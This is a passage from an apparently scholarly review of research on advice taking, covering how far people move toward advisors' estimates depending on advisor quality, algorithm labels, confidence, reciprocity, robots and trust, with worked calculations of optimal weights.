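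That is higher than the usual 0.3, partly because many of the experiments described the advisor as an expert. When the description was neutral and the question had a correct answer, the weight was 0.35. The analysis also leaves out Yaniv's 2004 experiments because Bailey and colleagues could not get the data they needed. The average weight in the first of those experiments was 0.27.

The averages differ widely between experiments, and almost none of the variation is due to chance. The standard deviation between experiments is about 0.16, so an average of 0.25 or 0.55 in a new experiment would not be surprising.

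### Describing the advisor

What people heard about the advisor affected the weight more clearly than anything else in the analysis.

| What the description suggests | Weight of advice | Weight corrected for missing studies |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Nothing either way | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| High quality | 0.48 | 0.41 |

A low-quality advisor is usually someone the experimenters called a novice, and a neutral advisor is typically another participant. High-quality advice may come from an expert or be the average of many earlier participants' estimates.

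The last column adjusts for studies that researchers may have left unpublished. In small studies, chance should push the average weight up about as often as down. If small studies with low weights seem to be missing, a method called "trim and fill" estimates how many are missing and adds them. It added eight studies for high-quality advisors and two for each of the other groups, which narrows the gap between the best and worst advisors from 0.16 to 0.12. The correction may go too far, because small studies can differ from large ones for other reasons. A separate test found clear signs of missing studies in the data as a whole, but not in any of the three groups.

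Bailey and colleagues are inconsistent about whether people distinguish low-quality advisors from neutral ones. Their regression, which controls for question type and rewards for accuracy, finds a difference (p = 0.037). But in their discussion they write that the weights given to the two kinds of advisor "did not differ", and they attribute this to people's fear of bad advice. Only 38 of the 346 results come from low-quality advisors, which is too few to be sure. A difference of about 0.05 in weight would be small even if it is real.

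They also conclude that only the perceived quality of advice matters, not its actual accuracy. Their analysis can't show this, because they could code accuracy for only 35% of the results and so left it out of the regression that compares the predictors.

### Questions without a correct answer

When the advisor's description was neutral, people gave a weight of 0.55 to advice on subjective or uncertain questions and 0.35 to advice on questions with a definite answer. Bailey and colleagues suggest that people see agreement as the best available standard for matters of opinion, or want to stay on good terms with the advisor. People may also feel less sure of their own answers to such questions.

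The result is hard to interpret because the category is very broad. It includes stock price forecasts, which eventually prove right or wrong, and five samples of people making them had average advice weights of only 0.27 to 0.42. It also includes two samples of children, about five years old, who decided how much to feed some animals. Their advice weights were 0.69 and 0.75, perhaps because young children take more advice in general.

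Being unsure of your own answer is a good reason to follow someone else only if they are likely to know more. *Context of advice*, the thesis chapter that reviews this research, describes experiments in which people relied more on advice when they had to judge a person's weight, or the number of coins in a jar, from a blurred photograph. If the advisor has to use the same blurred photograph, both people's errors grow and the best weight to give the advice may not change. In another experiment the chapter describes, people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. When there was no correct answer, the advisor couldn't know it either, yet people were more willing to take advice than when they could get about two thirds of the answers right.

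### Age, gender and culture

Bailey and colleagues found that age, gender and the individualism of the country where people lived had no effect on how far they moved toward advice. They also found no effect of whether people had to see the advice or could choose to, or of whether it came from one advisor or several, but few studies tested these last two factors.

The result for age comes mostly from adults between 18 and 65. Only two of the studies included anyone under 18, and only one looked at people over 65. In that study, people with an average age of 72 gave advice about rental prices a weight of 0.58, while students gave it 0.43. Other experiments found that children take more advice than young adults.

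The result for culture is also weak evidence, because experimenters in different countries asked different questions and recruited different kinds of people. Schultze and Chen found a difference of 0.07 between German and Chinese students who did the same task. A difference that small would be hard to detect across experiments whose averages differ much more for other reasons.

### The same message from two sources

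Experiments that change only the source give better evidence about the effect of its reliability. In Bochner and Insko's 1966 experiment on how much sleep people need, the message came from either a highly credible or a moderately credible source. Nemecek (1985) reviews this experiment and others like it in *The Effect of Disconfirmation and Discrepancy on Attitude Change*.

Bochner and Insko expected both sources to lose influence once the amount of sleep they recommended was low enough. But when the source was highly credible, people changed their opinions by more hours as the recommendation became more extreme, until the most extreme recommendation, where the change dropped sharply. That drop did not appear to be statistically significant.

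Nemecek concludes from the experiments as a group that a highly credible source is at least as persuasive as a moderately credible one when both give the same message. The moderately credible source has the most effect when its message is moderately far from the reader's view, and it starts to lose influence at a shorter distance than the highly credible source does.

One explanation is that people feel uncomfortable when someone disagrees with them. They can relieve the discomfort by changing their mind or by deciding that the source is no good, and the second is harder if the source is obviously competent.

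The same pattern can come from ordinary reasoning about reliability. Suppose a reader thinks people need eight hours of sleep and is typically wrong by an hour. The source is either competent, with errors of the same size, or incompetent, and picks a number between zero and eight at random. The reader should go halfway toward a competent source and ignore an incompetent one. The further the recommendation is from eight hours, the more likely the source is incompetent. The table shows how far the reader should move on average, depending on how much they trusted the source to begin with.

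| Recommended hours | Source 95% likely to be competent | Source 60% likely to be competent |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 29 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 6 | 56 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 5 | 74 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 4 | 53 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 3 | 11 minutes | 1 minute |

The more trusted source has more influence at every distance, and its influence peaks at a greater distance. So people may be reasoning quite well when they reject an extreme message from a doubtful source but take it more seriously from a good one. This doesn't apply when people already know exactly how reliable the source is, as they did in Schultze and Chen's rainfall experiment.

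In the sleep experiment, a message far from people's own view was also unexpected, so either the distance or the surprise could have affected how they responded. Nemecek suspected that surprise was the cause and tested this by varying the two separately with 183 students at a small college. Distance still had an effect when surprise was held constant.

A source can even be more persuasive when it takes a surprising position. In another 1966 experiment, by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, a convicted criminal and a prosecutor argued about how much power law enforcement should have. Both were more persuasive when they argued against their own interests. When both argued for more power, the criminal was slightly more persuasive than the prosecutor, though the difference could be due to chance. People seem to judge a source's reliability partly by whether the source has a reason to mislead them.

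### Earning and losing a reputation

Outside the laboratory, people often have to judge for themselves how reliable someone is. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, studied how they do it. Participants estimated the dates of historical events with help from advisors who differed in accuracy. Three experiments measured the weight of advice, and a fourth measured how much people would pay for advice.

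According to *Context of advice*, people gave more weight to the better advisors, especially when they received feedback on their own final answers. They did this to some extent even without feedback, perhaps because they knew enough history to notice a ridiculous date. But they gave the advice too little weight, considering how accurate it was. The average weight in the first experiment, with 25 students, was 0.29.

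People formed opinions of the advisors quickly, and Yaniv and Kleinberger concluded that advisors may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

It can be reasonable to lower your opinion of an advisor more after a bad answer than you raise it after a good one, because a bad answer can be stronger evidence. Suppose good advisors make a large mistake on 5% of questions and poor advisors on 40%. A poor advisor is then eight times as likely as a good one to make a large mistake, but a good advisor is only about 1.6 times as likely as a poor one to give a reasonable answer (95% against 60%). An advisor would need four or five reasonable answers to make up for one large mistake. People could still overreact to mistakes, but to show this, researchers would have to compare how much people lower their opinion with how much they should.

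An advisor's label may affect people more than their experience with the advisor does. *Context of advice* describes experiments by Önkal and colleagues in which people forecast stock prices with help from advisors. Calling an advisor an expert had a substantial effect. Letting people see how accurate the advisor was had no clear effect at first, although follow-up experiments found one. Relying on labels is a problem when the label is wrong or the advisor has none.

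Anxiety can also stop people from using what they know about an advisor. Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer showed participants how well an advisor had previously guessed the number of coins in a jar. Participants normally gave more weight to an advisor with a good record, but those the experimenters had made anxious did not.

People also respond to signs that have nothing to do with reliability. In a 2008 study by Gino, a coin flip decided whether participants paid for advice or got it free, and they gave the advice more weight when they had paid. Price is often a rough guide to quality, but here the advice was the same either way.

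### Advice that people know is worthless

People find it hard to ignore even a random number, which suggests that stubbornness or suspicion is not the main reason they give too little weight to advice. *On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) reports four experiments in which students estimated distances. The students moved toward advice even when the experimenters had told them it was useless.

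*Context of advice* reports that advice supposedly from a random number generator influenced people about as much as advice from human advisors who had not been described as very competent. People gave less weight to wildly implausible numbers but didn't ignore them completely. They gave more weight to high-ranking advisors than to low-ranking ones, although the advice was the same.

Bailey and colleagues report an average weight between 0.21 and 0.24 in each of the four experiments, but these figures combine all the types of advisor. The weight on random numbers was presumably somewhat lower.

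A small positive weight on worthless advice would not prove much by itself, because counting negative weights as 0 can produce one. But this way of counting would not easily explain why random numbers influenced people about as much as ordinary human advisors did.

Schultze and colleagues attribute the result to anchoring. The students still moved toward useless advice after the analysis accounted for how much they meant to use it. The anchoring effect was also the same whatever the quality of the advice. So when someone moves 30% of the way toward an expert's estimate, part of that move may come from anchoring rather than trust in the expert.

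Schultze's earlier dissertation, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* (2010), suggests how this might work. To decide whether a number could be right, people look for facts that fit it, and those facts then come to mind more easily when they make their final estimate. If the random number for the distance between two cities is 2,000 km, you might think of the mountains between them and how long the train takes. Schultze also found that people misjudged how valid the numbers were, so some may not have fully believed the numbers were useless.

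In the 2017 experiments, people gave the advice more weight after thinking of reasons it might be correct, and less after thinking of reasons it might be wrong. This supports the idea that what comes to mind affects how far people move toward advice. Thinking of reasons against a bad number might also be a simple way to resist it, although people would have to know it was bad.

Following random numbers can make estimates much less accurate. If your estimates are typically wrong by 200 km and the random numbers are typically wrong by 1,000 km, the best weight to give the random numbers is at most 0.04. Moving 20% of the way toward them every time would increase your error variance by 64%, and your typical error from 200 km to 256 km. The loss of accuracy may have been smaller in the experiments, because people gave less weight to the most implausible numbers.

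### Algorithms as advisors

People also have to judge the reliability of algorithms. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore introduced the term "algorithm appreciation" for their finding that people gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm than to advice labelled as coming from people. The questions included how much a person weighed, where songs would rank in the charts and whether two people would be attracted to each other.

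Himmelstein and Budescu found in their reanalysis that the label mattered because it led both ordinary participants and professionals to adopt the advice in full more often. The professionals gave advice less weight overall, averaging 0.24 compared with 0.33 for ordinary participants. Himmelstein and Budescu also found, in their own forecasting data, that people were more likely to adopt an algorithm's advice when the event was far in the future, a pattern they had missed in their earlier analysis.

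*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (2021) found a similar preference. In the third experiment, the advice was correct for half the questions and twice the correct answer for the other half. People gave the advice 0.06 more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, and the difference was about 0.04 larger on difficult questions. The 0.06 estimate is very uncertain, since the data are compatible with anything from about 0 to 0.12. If that whole difference came from people adopting advice they would otherwise have ignored, it would mean about six more copied answers in every hundred.

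By contrast, Önkal and colleagues found in 2009 that people forecasting stock prices gave the same advice less weight when told it came from a statistical model rather than a human expert. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (2020) also describes evidence that people adjust less toward advice labelled as statistical.

These results may conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compared algorithms with different kinds of human adviser. Önkal and colleagues used an expert, while in at least some of Logg and colleagues' experiments the human advice came from earlier participants. People may trust an algorithm more than a stranger but less than an expert.

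Liu and Sinchaisri's 2026 experiment is the most recent one with separate weights for human and AI advice. Its results fit this pattern, although people gave the human expert (0.44) only slightly more weight than the two AI systems (0.38 and 0.41). Another speaker at the 2026 conference where Helmer and colleagues presented their analysis reported that people showed algorithm appreciation, and no aversion, when they got advice from an algorithm or from an algorithm and a person together.

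These experiments mostly measure how people respond to the label, often with the same number under both labels, so they can't show whether people give real AI systems the right weight. For many of the questions researchers ask, such as the year the Suez Canal opened, a current language model will almost always give the correct answer. The best weight on its answer is then close to 1, and someone who moves only 40% of the way to a correct answer keeps 60% of their original error.

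### How much the source should matter

People give more weight to better sources, but the differences in weight are much smaller than they should be if the sources really differ in reliability. The best weight depends on the ratio of the two error variances, so it is very sensitive to differences in typical error. The table below compares the best weights with those in Bailey and colleagues' analysis. It assumes that a "high-quality" advisor typically misses by half as much as the judge and a "low-quality" one by twice as much. The figures for the random number use the earlier example.

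| Source | Typical error, relative to the judge's | Best weight | Weight people give | Error variance left at the best weight | Error variance left at the weight people give |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | Half | 0.80 | 0.48 | 20% | 33% |
| Neutral | The same | 0.50 | 0.37 | 50% | 53% |
| Low quality | Twice | 0.20 | 0.32 | 80% | 87% |
| Random number | Five times | 0.04 | 0.20 (assumed) | 96% | 164% |

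The best weight to give advice falls from 0.80 for the high-quality advisor to 0.20 for the low-quality one, but the weight people actually give it falls only from 0.48 to 0.32. So people give too little weight to good sources and too much to bad ones. If they move by the same fraction each time, they still get most of the possible benefit from the first three sources.

You can also use the formula in reverse to find what people would have to believe for these weights to be right. A weight of 0.48 is best if the advisor's error variance is 1.08 times your own, and a weight of 0.32 if it is 2.1 times. So people act as if an expert were slightly less reliable than themselves, and as if a novice's typical error were only about 40% larger than an expert's.

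This doesn't prove that people are making a mistake, because most experimenters don't tell participants how much better the expert is. Someone who reads that the advisor is "an expert" may reasonably wonder what that means or whether it is true. If they are unsure, they should weight experts and novices more similarly than the table does. *Context of advice* points out that many studies don't report enough to calculate the best weight. But where researchers could calculate it, as in Yaniv and Kleinberger's experiments, people still gave too little weight to the advice.

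Overrating yourself can't fully explain the pattern. Under Bednarik and Schultze's formula, someone who overrates themselves threefold would give the high-quality advisor in the table a weight of 0.57 and the low-quality one a weight of only 0.08. That would explain why people neglect experts, but it also predicts that they almost ignore novices, which they don't. Something else must be pulling them toward bad advice. It may be anchoring, or it may be courtesy, since Harvey and Fischer found that even experienced judges took some advice from novices.

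The number of people behind a piece of advice is a cleaner test because it doesn't depend on what "expert" means. If everyone is equally reliable, the best weight to give the average of n other people's estimates is n/(n + 1), which rises from one half for one person to two thirds for two. This holds even if everyone's errors are equally correlated, because the person receiving the advice shares the common error too. Yet Minson and Mueller found in 2012 that people gave almost the same weight to an estimate from a pair as to one from a single person.

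The gap can be much larger than that. In one of Logg and colleagues' experiments, the advice about song rankings drew on 275 people. If each of them was about as good at the task as the person being advised, the best weight to put on the advice was above 0.99, but the average weight participants put on it was 0.29.

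## Own confidence and the other person's confidence

People often know nothing about an advisor's record or expertise, but they can usually tell how sure the advisor seems, and they have some sense of how sure they are themselves. In *Own and others' confidence in social information use*, Gradassi, van den Bos and Molleman (2026) tested how the two kinds of confidence work together. Participants moved furthest toward the other person's answer when they were unsure and the other person was sure, but even then they moved no more than halfway on average.

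### Counting animals and predicting an election

In the first experiment, 203 Americans looked at 20 pictures of 50 to 100 animals for six seconds each. After each picture they estimated the number of animals and rated their confidence from 1 ("Not confident at all") to 10 ("Extremely confident"). They then saw a peer's estimate and confidence rating and gave a second estimate. One randomly chosen round determined their bonus, which was up to $1 and fell by five cents for every animal they were off. Their confidence ratings did not affect their pay.

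The peers were real people who had done the task earlier. In each round, the computer searched for a peer whose estimate was about 20% away from the participant's own, in the direction of the correct answer. It chose a peer with a rating of 4 or lower in eight rounds and one with a rating of 7 or higher in another eight. In the other four rounds, which the main analysis leaves out, the peer's rating was 5 or 6.

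In the second experiment, about a week before the 2020 presidential election, 213 Americans predicted how many of every 100 voters in each of 20 states would choose the Democrats or the Republicans. They rated their confidence as "low" or "high" and saw an earlier participant's prediction and rating. In most rounds, the computer tried to choose a prediction 10% to 19% away from their own.

This time the ratings affected pay. Two rounds counted toward the bonus, and a round marked "high" was twice as likely to be one of them, so people had a reason to give that rating to the states they knew best. But marking every state "high" gave the same chances as marking every state "low", so the rule rewarded people for knowing which of their own predictions were better, not for knowing whether their predictions were better than other people's.

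Participants received no feedback on anyone's accuracy until they had finished, so they could not learn whether the confident peers deserved more trust.

### How far people moved

The mean weight of advice was 0.37 in the animal task and 0.30 in the election task. These averages leave out answers that moved away from the peer's estimate or overshot it, which made up 8% of rounds in the first experiment and 16% in the second.

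The table shows the approximate weight for each combination of confidence levels. Gradassi and colleagues report the weights for an unsure participant and a sure peer, and the others follow from the differences in their regression. The last column gives the best weights if a sure person's error variance is one third of an unsure person's.

| Participant | Peer | Animals | Election | Best weight in this example |
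|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Unsure | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Unsure | Sure | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Sure | Unsure | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Sure | Sure | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

People discounted the peer's estimate even when both were equally confident, so not knowing how confident the peer was can't be the only reason for egocentric discounting.

Confident peers had more influence than unsure ones, especially on participants who were unsure themselves. In the animal task, unsure participants gave a peer's answer 0.12 more weight when the peer was confident, and confident participants gave it 0.05 more. In the election task, the increases were 0.08 and 0.05.

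The formula for the best weight does not predict this difference. In the table's example, a sure peer deserves 0.25 more weight than an unsure one whether or not the participant is sure. Gradassi and colleagues suggest that confident people save effort by ignoring information they don't think they need. People who overrate themselves would also respond somewhat less to a peer's confidence when they are sure, but under Bednarik and Schultze's formula, overrating explains only about 0.01 of the 0.07 difference in the animal task.

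The researchers also made people less sure by covering part of the picture in half of the rounds. Participants gave the peer's estimate about 0.05 more weight in these rounds, although the peer had seen the same partly covered picture and so had no obvious advantage.

In the election task, participants gave about the same weight to a peer's prediction whether or not it favoured their own party, so political loyalty had no clear effect. They moved slightly further when they and the peer expected the same party to win the state.

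### More compromises and more copying

Most participants' responses were compromises.

| Response | Animals | Election |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 19% | 30% |
| Compromise | 72% | 60% |
| Adopt | 9% | 8% |

These shares and the mean weights imply that people who compromised moved about 39% of the way in the animal task and 37% in the election task. The average was lower in the election task mostly because more people kept their own answers. They may have done so because their peers' predictions were closer to their own, since Schultze and colleagues' students also kept their answers more often when the advice was close.

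Other experiments that showed people a peer's confidence found much less compromise. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues, 2013), 59 people answered 15 factual questions, then revised their answers after seeing someone else's answer and confidence. In a later variant, *Opinion Formation by Social Influence*, people kept their answers almost 60% of the time. *Confidence, advice seeking and changes of mind in decision making* (Pescetelli, Hauperich and Yeung) also found that people doing a perceptual task often ignored advice or accepted it outright instead of adjusting their confidence in proportion to the evidence.

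In Gradassi and colleagues' experiments, a sure peer made unsure participants more likely both to compromise and to copy. In the animal task, the odds that they compromised rather than kept their own answer were about four times as high with a sure peer as with an unsure one. In the election task, they were 2.4 times as high. The odds that they copied the peer's answer rather than kept their own were about 15 times as high in the animal task and about four times as high in the election task, though these two figures are less certain because few people copied.

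The extra compromises can improve accuracy even if a peer's confidence doesn't predict their accuracy, but the extra copying helps only if confident peers are more accurate.

### When confidence is worth following

A confident answer deserves more weight only if confident people tend to be closer to the truth, and they often are. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) point out in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* that in many perceptual tasks, people's more confident judgments are more often correct.

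Pescetelli and Yeung also propose that people use their own confidence to judge an advisor when nobody tells them the right answers. Suppose you answer questions with two options, and you are right 90% of the time when you feel sure and 55% of the time when you don't. An advisor who is right 70% of the time disagrees with you. If your errors are independent of the advisor's, the advisor has a 21% chance of being right when you are sure and a 66% chance when you are unsure. You can reasonably dismiss the advisor when you are sure, but only if your confidence is justified.

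Confidence is less useful when people don't know how good their answers are. Knowledge at Wharton describes a paper, *Wise Teamwork*, which found that groups gained less from discussing numerical estimates when members' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Experts may also sound less sure than people with a superficial understanding of a subject. Gradassi and colleagues give climate change as an example.

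Gradassi and colleagues do not report in their main text whether confidence tracked accuracy in their experiments. In the animal task, the way the computer picked peers would also have hidden much of any such link. It aimed for an estimate 20% away in the right direction whether the peer was sure or unsure, so both kinds of peer gave similar estimates. Moving further toward either kind usually improved accuracy. Someone who moved halfway toward an estimate 20% away in the right direction became more accurate whenever their first estimate was off by more than 5% of its value.

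The experiments therefore show that people follow confidence, but not whether they are right to. A rough calculation suggests that doing so has little effect on accuracy. If people are sure half the time, and sure people have one third of the error variance of unsure people, the participants' weights in the animal task would leave 49% of the original error variance. Always moving 40% of the way, regardless of confidence, would leave 52%. The best weights would leave 44%, so the participants would still miss much of the benefit of knowing who is sure. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, the participants' weights would leave 53%, compared with 52% for always moving 40% of the way.

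A better test would control how much reason people have to be confident, so that we can calculate how much confidence should matter. One task in *Neural correlates of Bayesian social belief updating in the medial prefrontal cortex* shows people either 5 or 45 mushrooms before they estimate the percentage of blue mushrooms in a forest. If the mushrooms are a random sample, an estimate from 45 has one ninth of the error variance of an estimate from 5. Someone who has seen 5 should then give a weight of 0.9 to the estimate of a peer who has seen 45.

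### People who pretend to be sure

Gradassi and colleagues warn that people can gain influence over unsure listeners by pretending to be confident. They think trusting a confident person may be reasonable when both people want the same outcome, as on a hiring committee, but is riskier when the confident person is selling something.

Suppose you correctly think a used car is worth $8,000, but you aren't sure. The seller firmly says it is worth $12,000. If you average the two estimates, you will value it at $10,000 and may pay $2,000 too much. Averaging works well when people make honest, independent errors, but it gives little protection against someone who deliberately names a number far from the truth.

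A dishonest person may also try to make you doubt yourself first. In the animal task, people gave a sure peer's answer a weight of about 0.38 when they were sure of their own and 0.50 when they were not. Gradassi and colleagues note that misinformation campaigns often spread doubt about a scientific consensus, and suggest that strengthening people's confidence in what they know may protect them. This would help only if their beliefs are correct.

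The experiments did not test how people respond to pretended confidence. The peers had made their estimates alone and had no reason to exaggerate how sure they were, so people might trust a salesperson less than they trusted these strangers. Advisors who turn out to be confident and wrong may lose credibility, but Gradassi and colleagues' participants had no way to find out who was wrong.

Sounding certain does not always make advice more appealing. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* describes experiments from 2018 in which people predicted the results of baseball games. They were more likely to prefer the second of two advisors when that advisor gave uncertain advice, such as a percentage chance that a team would win. According to Gaertig and Simmons (2023), the evidence is mixed on whether people follow an estimate more or less when the advisor adds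 a range of plausible values.

These findings may be consistent if people distinguish between uncertainty about the world and doubt about the advisor's ability. Nobody can know who will win a baseball game, so a 60% chance may be the best possible answer. But low confidence in a count of animals suggests that the advisor did not get a good look at them.

### Becoming surer without changing the answer

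Seeing advice can also change people's confidence. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, found that when a high-quality advisor largely agreed with people, they hardly changed their estimates but became significantly more confident. Schultze and colleagues had seen the same effect in students' confidence ratings.

Soll and colleagues instead looked at the probabilities people gave to all the possible answers. In *Do Belief Distributions Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons (2023) collected such probabilities by dividing the possible answers into intervals and having people use sliders to show how likely they thought each interval was to contain the correct answer.

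In this invented example, someone guesses that a jar holds 160 sweets. An advisor says 165, and the person keeps the answer of 160.

| Number of sweets | Probability before advice | Probability after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 10% | 3% |
| 100 to 139 | 25% | 20% |
| 140 to 179 | 30% | 54% |
| 180 to 219 | 25% | 20% |
| 220 or more | 10% | 3% |

The weight of advice is 0, the same as if the person had ignored the advisor, but the advice raised the probability of the middle interval by 24 percentage points. Soll and colleagues' measure, the "influence of advice", reflects changes in both the person's best guess and their confidence, so it can be high even when the best guess stays the same. They conclude that people use advice more than researchers generally suspect.

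Gradassi and colleagues' experiments could not show much of this effect. Participants reported their confidence only before the advice, and the researchers kept most peers' estimates at least 10% away from the participant's own, so there were few rounds in which the two nearly agreed.

It is often reasonable for people to become more confident when someone else agrees with them. If two equally reliable people make independent, normally distributed errors and give almost the same answer, the error variance of that answer is half that of either person's answer alone. But people tend to be too confident before they receive any advice, as *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023) discusses.

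Suppose your guesses about sweets are typically wrong by 40, but you think they are wrong by only 28. An equally reliable advisor then independently gives nearly the same answer. Your typical error in such cases is about 28, so you would be right to leave your confidence unchanged. If you treat the agreement as new evidence and cut your expected error to 20, you will still be too confident. If your errors and the advisor's have a correlation of 0.5, your typical error when you agree is about 35, so cutting your expected error to 20 would make you even more overconfident than you were at the start.

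## Partners who influence each other

In most judge-advisor experiments, the advisor never learns what the judge did with the advice. People who work together usually do, so they may move toward each other's answers partly out of courtesy. Mahmoodi, Bahrami and Mehring (2018), in *Reciprocity of social influence*, found that people gave more weight to a partner who had been giving weight to them. But the difference in weight was only about 0.06, so such courtesy seems to explain a small part of a typical compromise.

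### Following people who follow you

In the first experiment, 20 students at the University of Freiburg watched 91 blurred dots flash on a screen in under a second and a half, and marked where the first dot had appeared. They then saw a partner's answer. In some rounds they revised their own answer, and in others they watched the partner revise. A revised answer had to lie between the two original answers, so every weight was between 0 and 1.

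The students thought they had three partners in other rooms, but a computer generated all the partners' answers. The partners' first answers were equally accurate, and only their revisions differed. One partner moved 55% of the way toward the student's answer on average, another moved 30%, and the third never had a turn to revise.

The students gave their partners a mean weight of 0.36. They moved further toward the partner who moved 55% than toward either of the others, with no clear difference between the other two. None of these partners was really stubborn, since someone who moves 30% of the way is about as responsive as most people in advice experiments. The students may have rewarded the more responsive partner, but the results don't show whether people also punish a stubborn one.

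The second experiment included a stubborn partner. Thirty students worked with the same partner throughout, who moved 50% of the way toward the student's answer in one half of the experiment and 7% in the other. Students gave the partner more weight in the responsive half, by 0.05 if that half came first and by 0.08 if it came second. Their mean weight across both halves was 0.34, which implies that they moved about 37% of the way toward the responsive partner and 31% toward the stubborn one.

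The students rated the partner's accuracy about the same in both halves, which doesn't support the idea that a partner who takes your advice simply seems more competent. They rated their own accuracy lower when the partner ignored them, so if they had only wanted to be accurate, they should have moved further toward the partner in that half.

Another 30 students did the same task after hearing that their partner was a computer, and the effect disappeared. Most moved slightly further toward the computer in the half where it barely moved toward them, although this could be chance. So people seem to return influence only if they think their partner is a person.

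The students also gave the computer more weight overall, 0.42 compared with 0.34 for the supposed human. They had no reason to be polite to a computer, and they did not rate it as more accurate than the other group rated its human partner, so courtesy can't be the main reason people compromise. Rivalry may even make people compromise less when the partner is human. Mahmoodi and colleagues suggest that people may ignore a partner who ignores them because they don't want to accept a lower status.

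Mahmoodi and colleagues also argue that people give up some accuracy in order to reciprocate. But in this experiment, returning influence to a responsive partner probably made students more accurate. The computer made errors like those of ten people who had done the task earlier, so the best weight was probably near 0.5. If the two partners' errors are independent and equally large, a weight of 0.37 leaves 53% of one person's error variance, and a weight of 0.31 leaves 57%. Reciprocity does more harm when the responsive partner is unreliable or the stubborn one is an expert.

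### A third person, a computer and a robot

People may even pass influence on to someone who has done nothing to earn it. Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021), in *Dynamic modulation of social influence by indirect reciprocity*, had 36 people watch two dots flash 8 to 16 cm apart on a line and then touch a point the same distance beyond the second dot. The participants believed they had two partners. In alternate rounds, they could revise their answer after seeing the first partner's. In the other rounds, they watched the second partner revise, who moved, on average, either 64% or 18% of the way toward the participant's answer.

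When the second partner moved further, participants gave the first partner's answers a weight of 0.29, compared with 0.26 when the second partner moved less. Simple repayment cannot explain this difference, because the first partner had not done the participants any favours. A change in perceived accuracy is also an unlikely explanation, since participants gave the first partner the same average rating in both cases.

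Everyone could supposedly see everyone else's answers, so participants may have wanted the second partner to see them as people who listen. To test this, Zonca and colleagues changed the order of the last rounds. Participants watched the second partner revise 11 times in a row, then made 11 revisions of their own, knowing the experiment would end there. When the second partner could no longer repay them, participants put about 0.03 less weight on the first partner's answers.

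Another 36 people did the task knowing that computers generated all the answers. They gave the first partner a weight of 0.31 when the second was responsive and 0.33 when it was not, a difference that could be due to chance. The weight they gave fell by only 0.01 in the last rounds. They gave the first partner more weight the more accurate they thought it was compared with themselves. The people who thought they had human partners showed no clear link between perceived accuracy and weight, so something else seems to have affected how far they moved.

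An effect of 0.03 hardly matters for accuracy here. The first partner's answers were off by 10% of the length on average, and the participants' own first answers by 22%. If we treat these as typical errors, the best weight on the partner's answer was about 0.83, so even the most courteous participants moved much too little on average.

The same researchers also tested whether people would show a machine with a human-like body the courtesy they do not show a computer. In *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence* (Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti, 2021), 25 people worked with a computer. Another 25 first met iCub, a humanoid robot that greeted them, waved and told them they would play a game together. These participants then did the task in another room, where the answers attributed to the robot came from the same program as the computer's.

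At first, participants gave the robot's answers a weight of 0.35 and the computer's 0.26, so meeting the robot seems to have made people more willing to follow it. But neither group showed the reciprocity that people show toward other people. Both gave the partner about 0.02 less weight when it was responsive than when it was stubborn, a difference that could be due to chance. Looking and behaving somewhat like a person is therefore not enough to produce reciprocity, at least after a short, scripted meeting.

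Zonca and colleagues still see signs of politeness toward the robot. When the robot moved far toward participants' answers, the participants' own first estimates became less accurate, which the researchers interpret as a loss of confidence in the robot. Yet participants gave its answers as much weight as before, perhaps because they did not want to reveal their doubts. This is speculative, because the unchanged weight is a sign of politeness only if it would otherwise have fallen.

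### Advisors who show trust

An advisor can also gain influence by showing trust before giving any advice. In *Trust is a two-way street*, Haran and Weisel (2025) began with a game in which the advisor had ten points and could send the participant either one or all ten. The points sent tripled in value, and the participant would later decide how many to return. An advisor who sent all ten was trusting the participant to return some.

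The participant then estimated the average of 100 numbers after seeing five of them, and received advice from the same person, who had seen 20. The advice was identical in all conditions, but participants gave it a weight of 0.65 if the advisor had trusted them and 0.45 if not.

This difference is much larger than in the experiments on returning influence, but gratitude can explain only part of it. Participants who had only watched the advisor trust somebody else gave the advice a weight of 0.62, compared with 0.51 for those who had watched the advisor distrust somebody else. Others played the game with one person and then got advice from someone who had not played. They gave the advice a weight of 0.62 after being trusted and 0.57 after being distrusted. Haran and Weisel could not distinguish this last difference from chance, but it is consistent with the difference of 0.03 that Zonca and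 colleagues found when people passed influence on to a third person.

Participants also saw trusting advisors as more competent. In the main condition, they thought that these advisors had given accurate advice in 5.2 of the eight rounds, compared with 4.1 for distrusting advisors. But trust still raised the weight participants gave to advice by about 0.09 when the analysis accounted for these estimates. In a further study, employed professionals read about a senior colleague who either trusted or distrusted them with an important task. Both the colleague's apparent competence and the wish to reciprocate helped explain how willing they were to follow the colleague's later recommendation.

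In most of the experiments, however, people who returned more points to the advisor did not give the advice more weight, so following advice does not seem to be just another way of returning a favor.

People gave more weight to advice from advisors who had trusted them, whether the advice was good or bad. In one experiment, 404 participants saw ten of the numbers, while the advisor saw either 20 or five. The best weight to give the advice was 0.72 when the advisor had seen more numbers and 0.31 when the advisor had seen fewer. Participants gave too little weight to the better-informed advisor, but came closer to the best weight if that advisor had trusted them. They gave too much weight to the less-informed advisor if that advisor had trusted them. Advisors could therefore gain more influence than they deserve by appearing to trust the people they advise.

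### Sharing confidence in a joint decision

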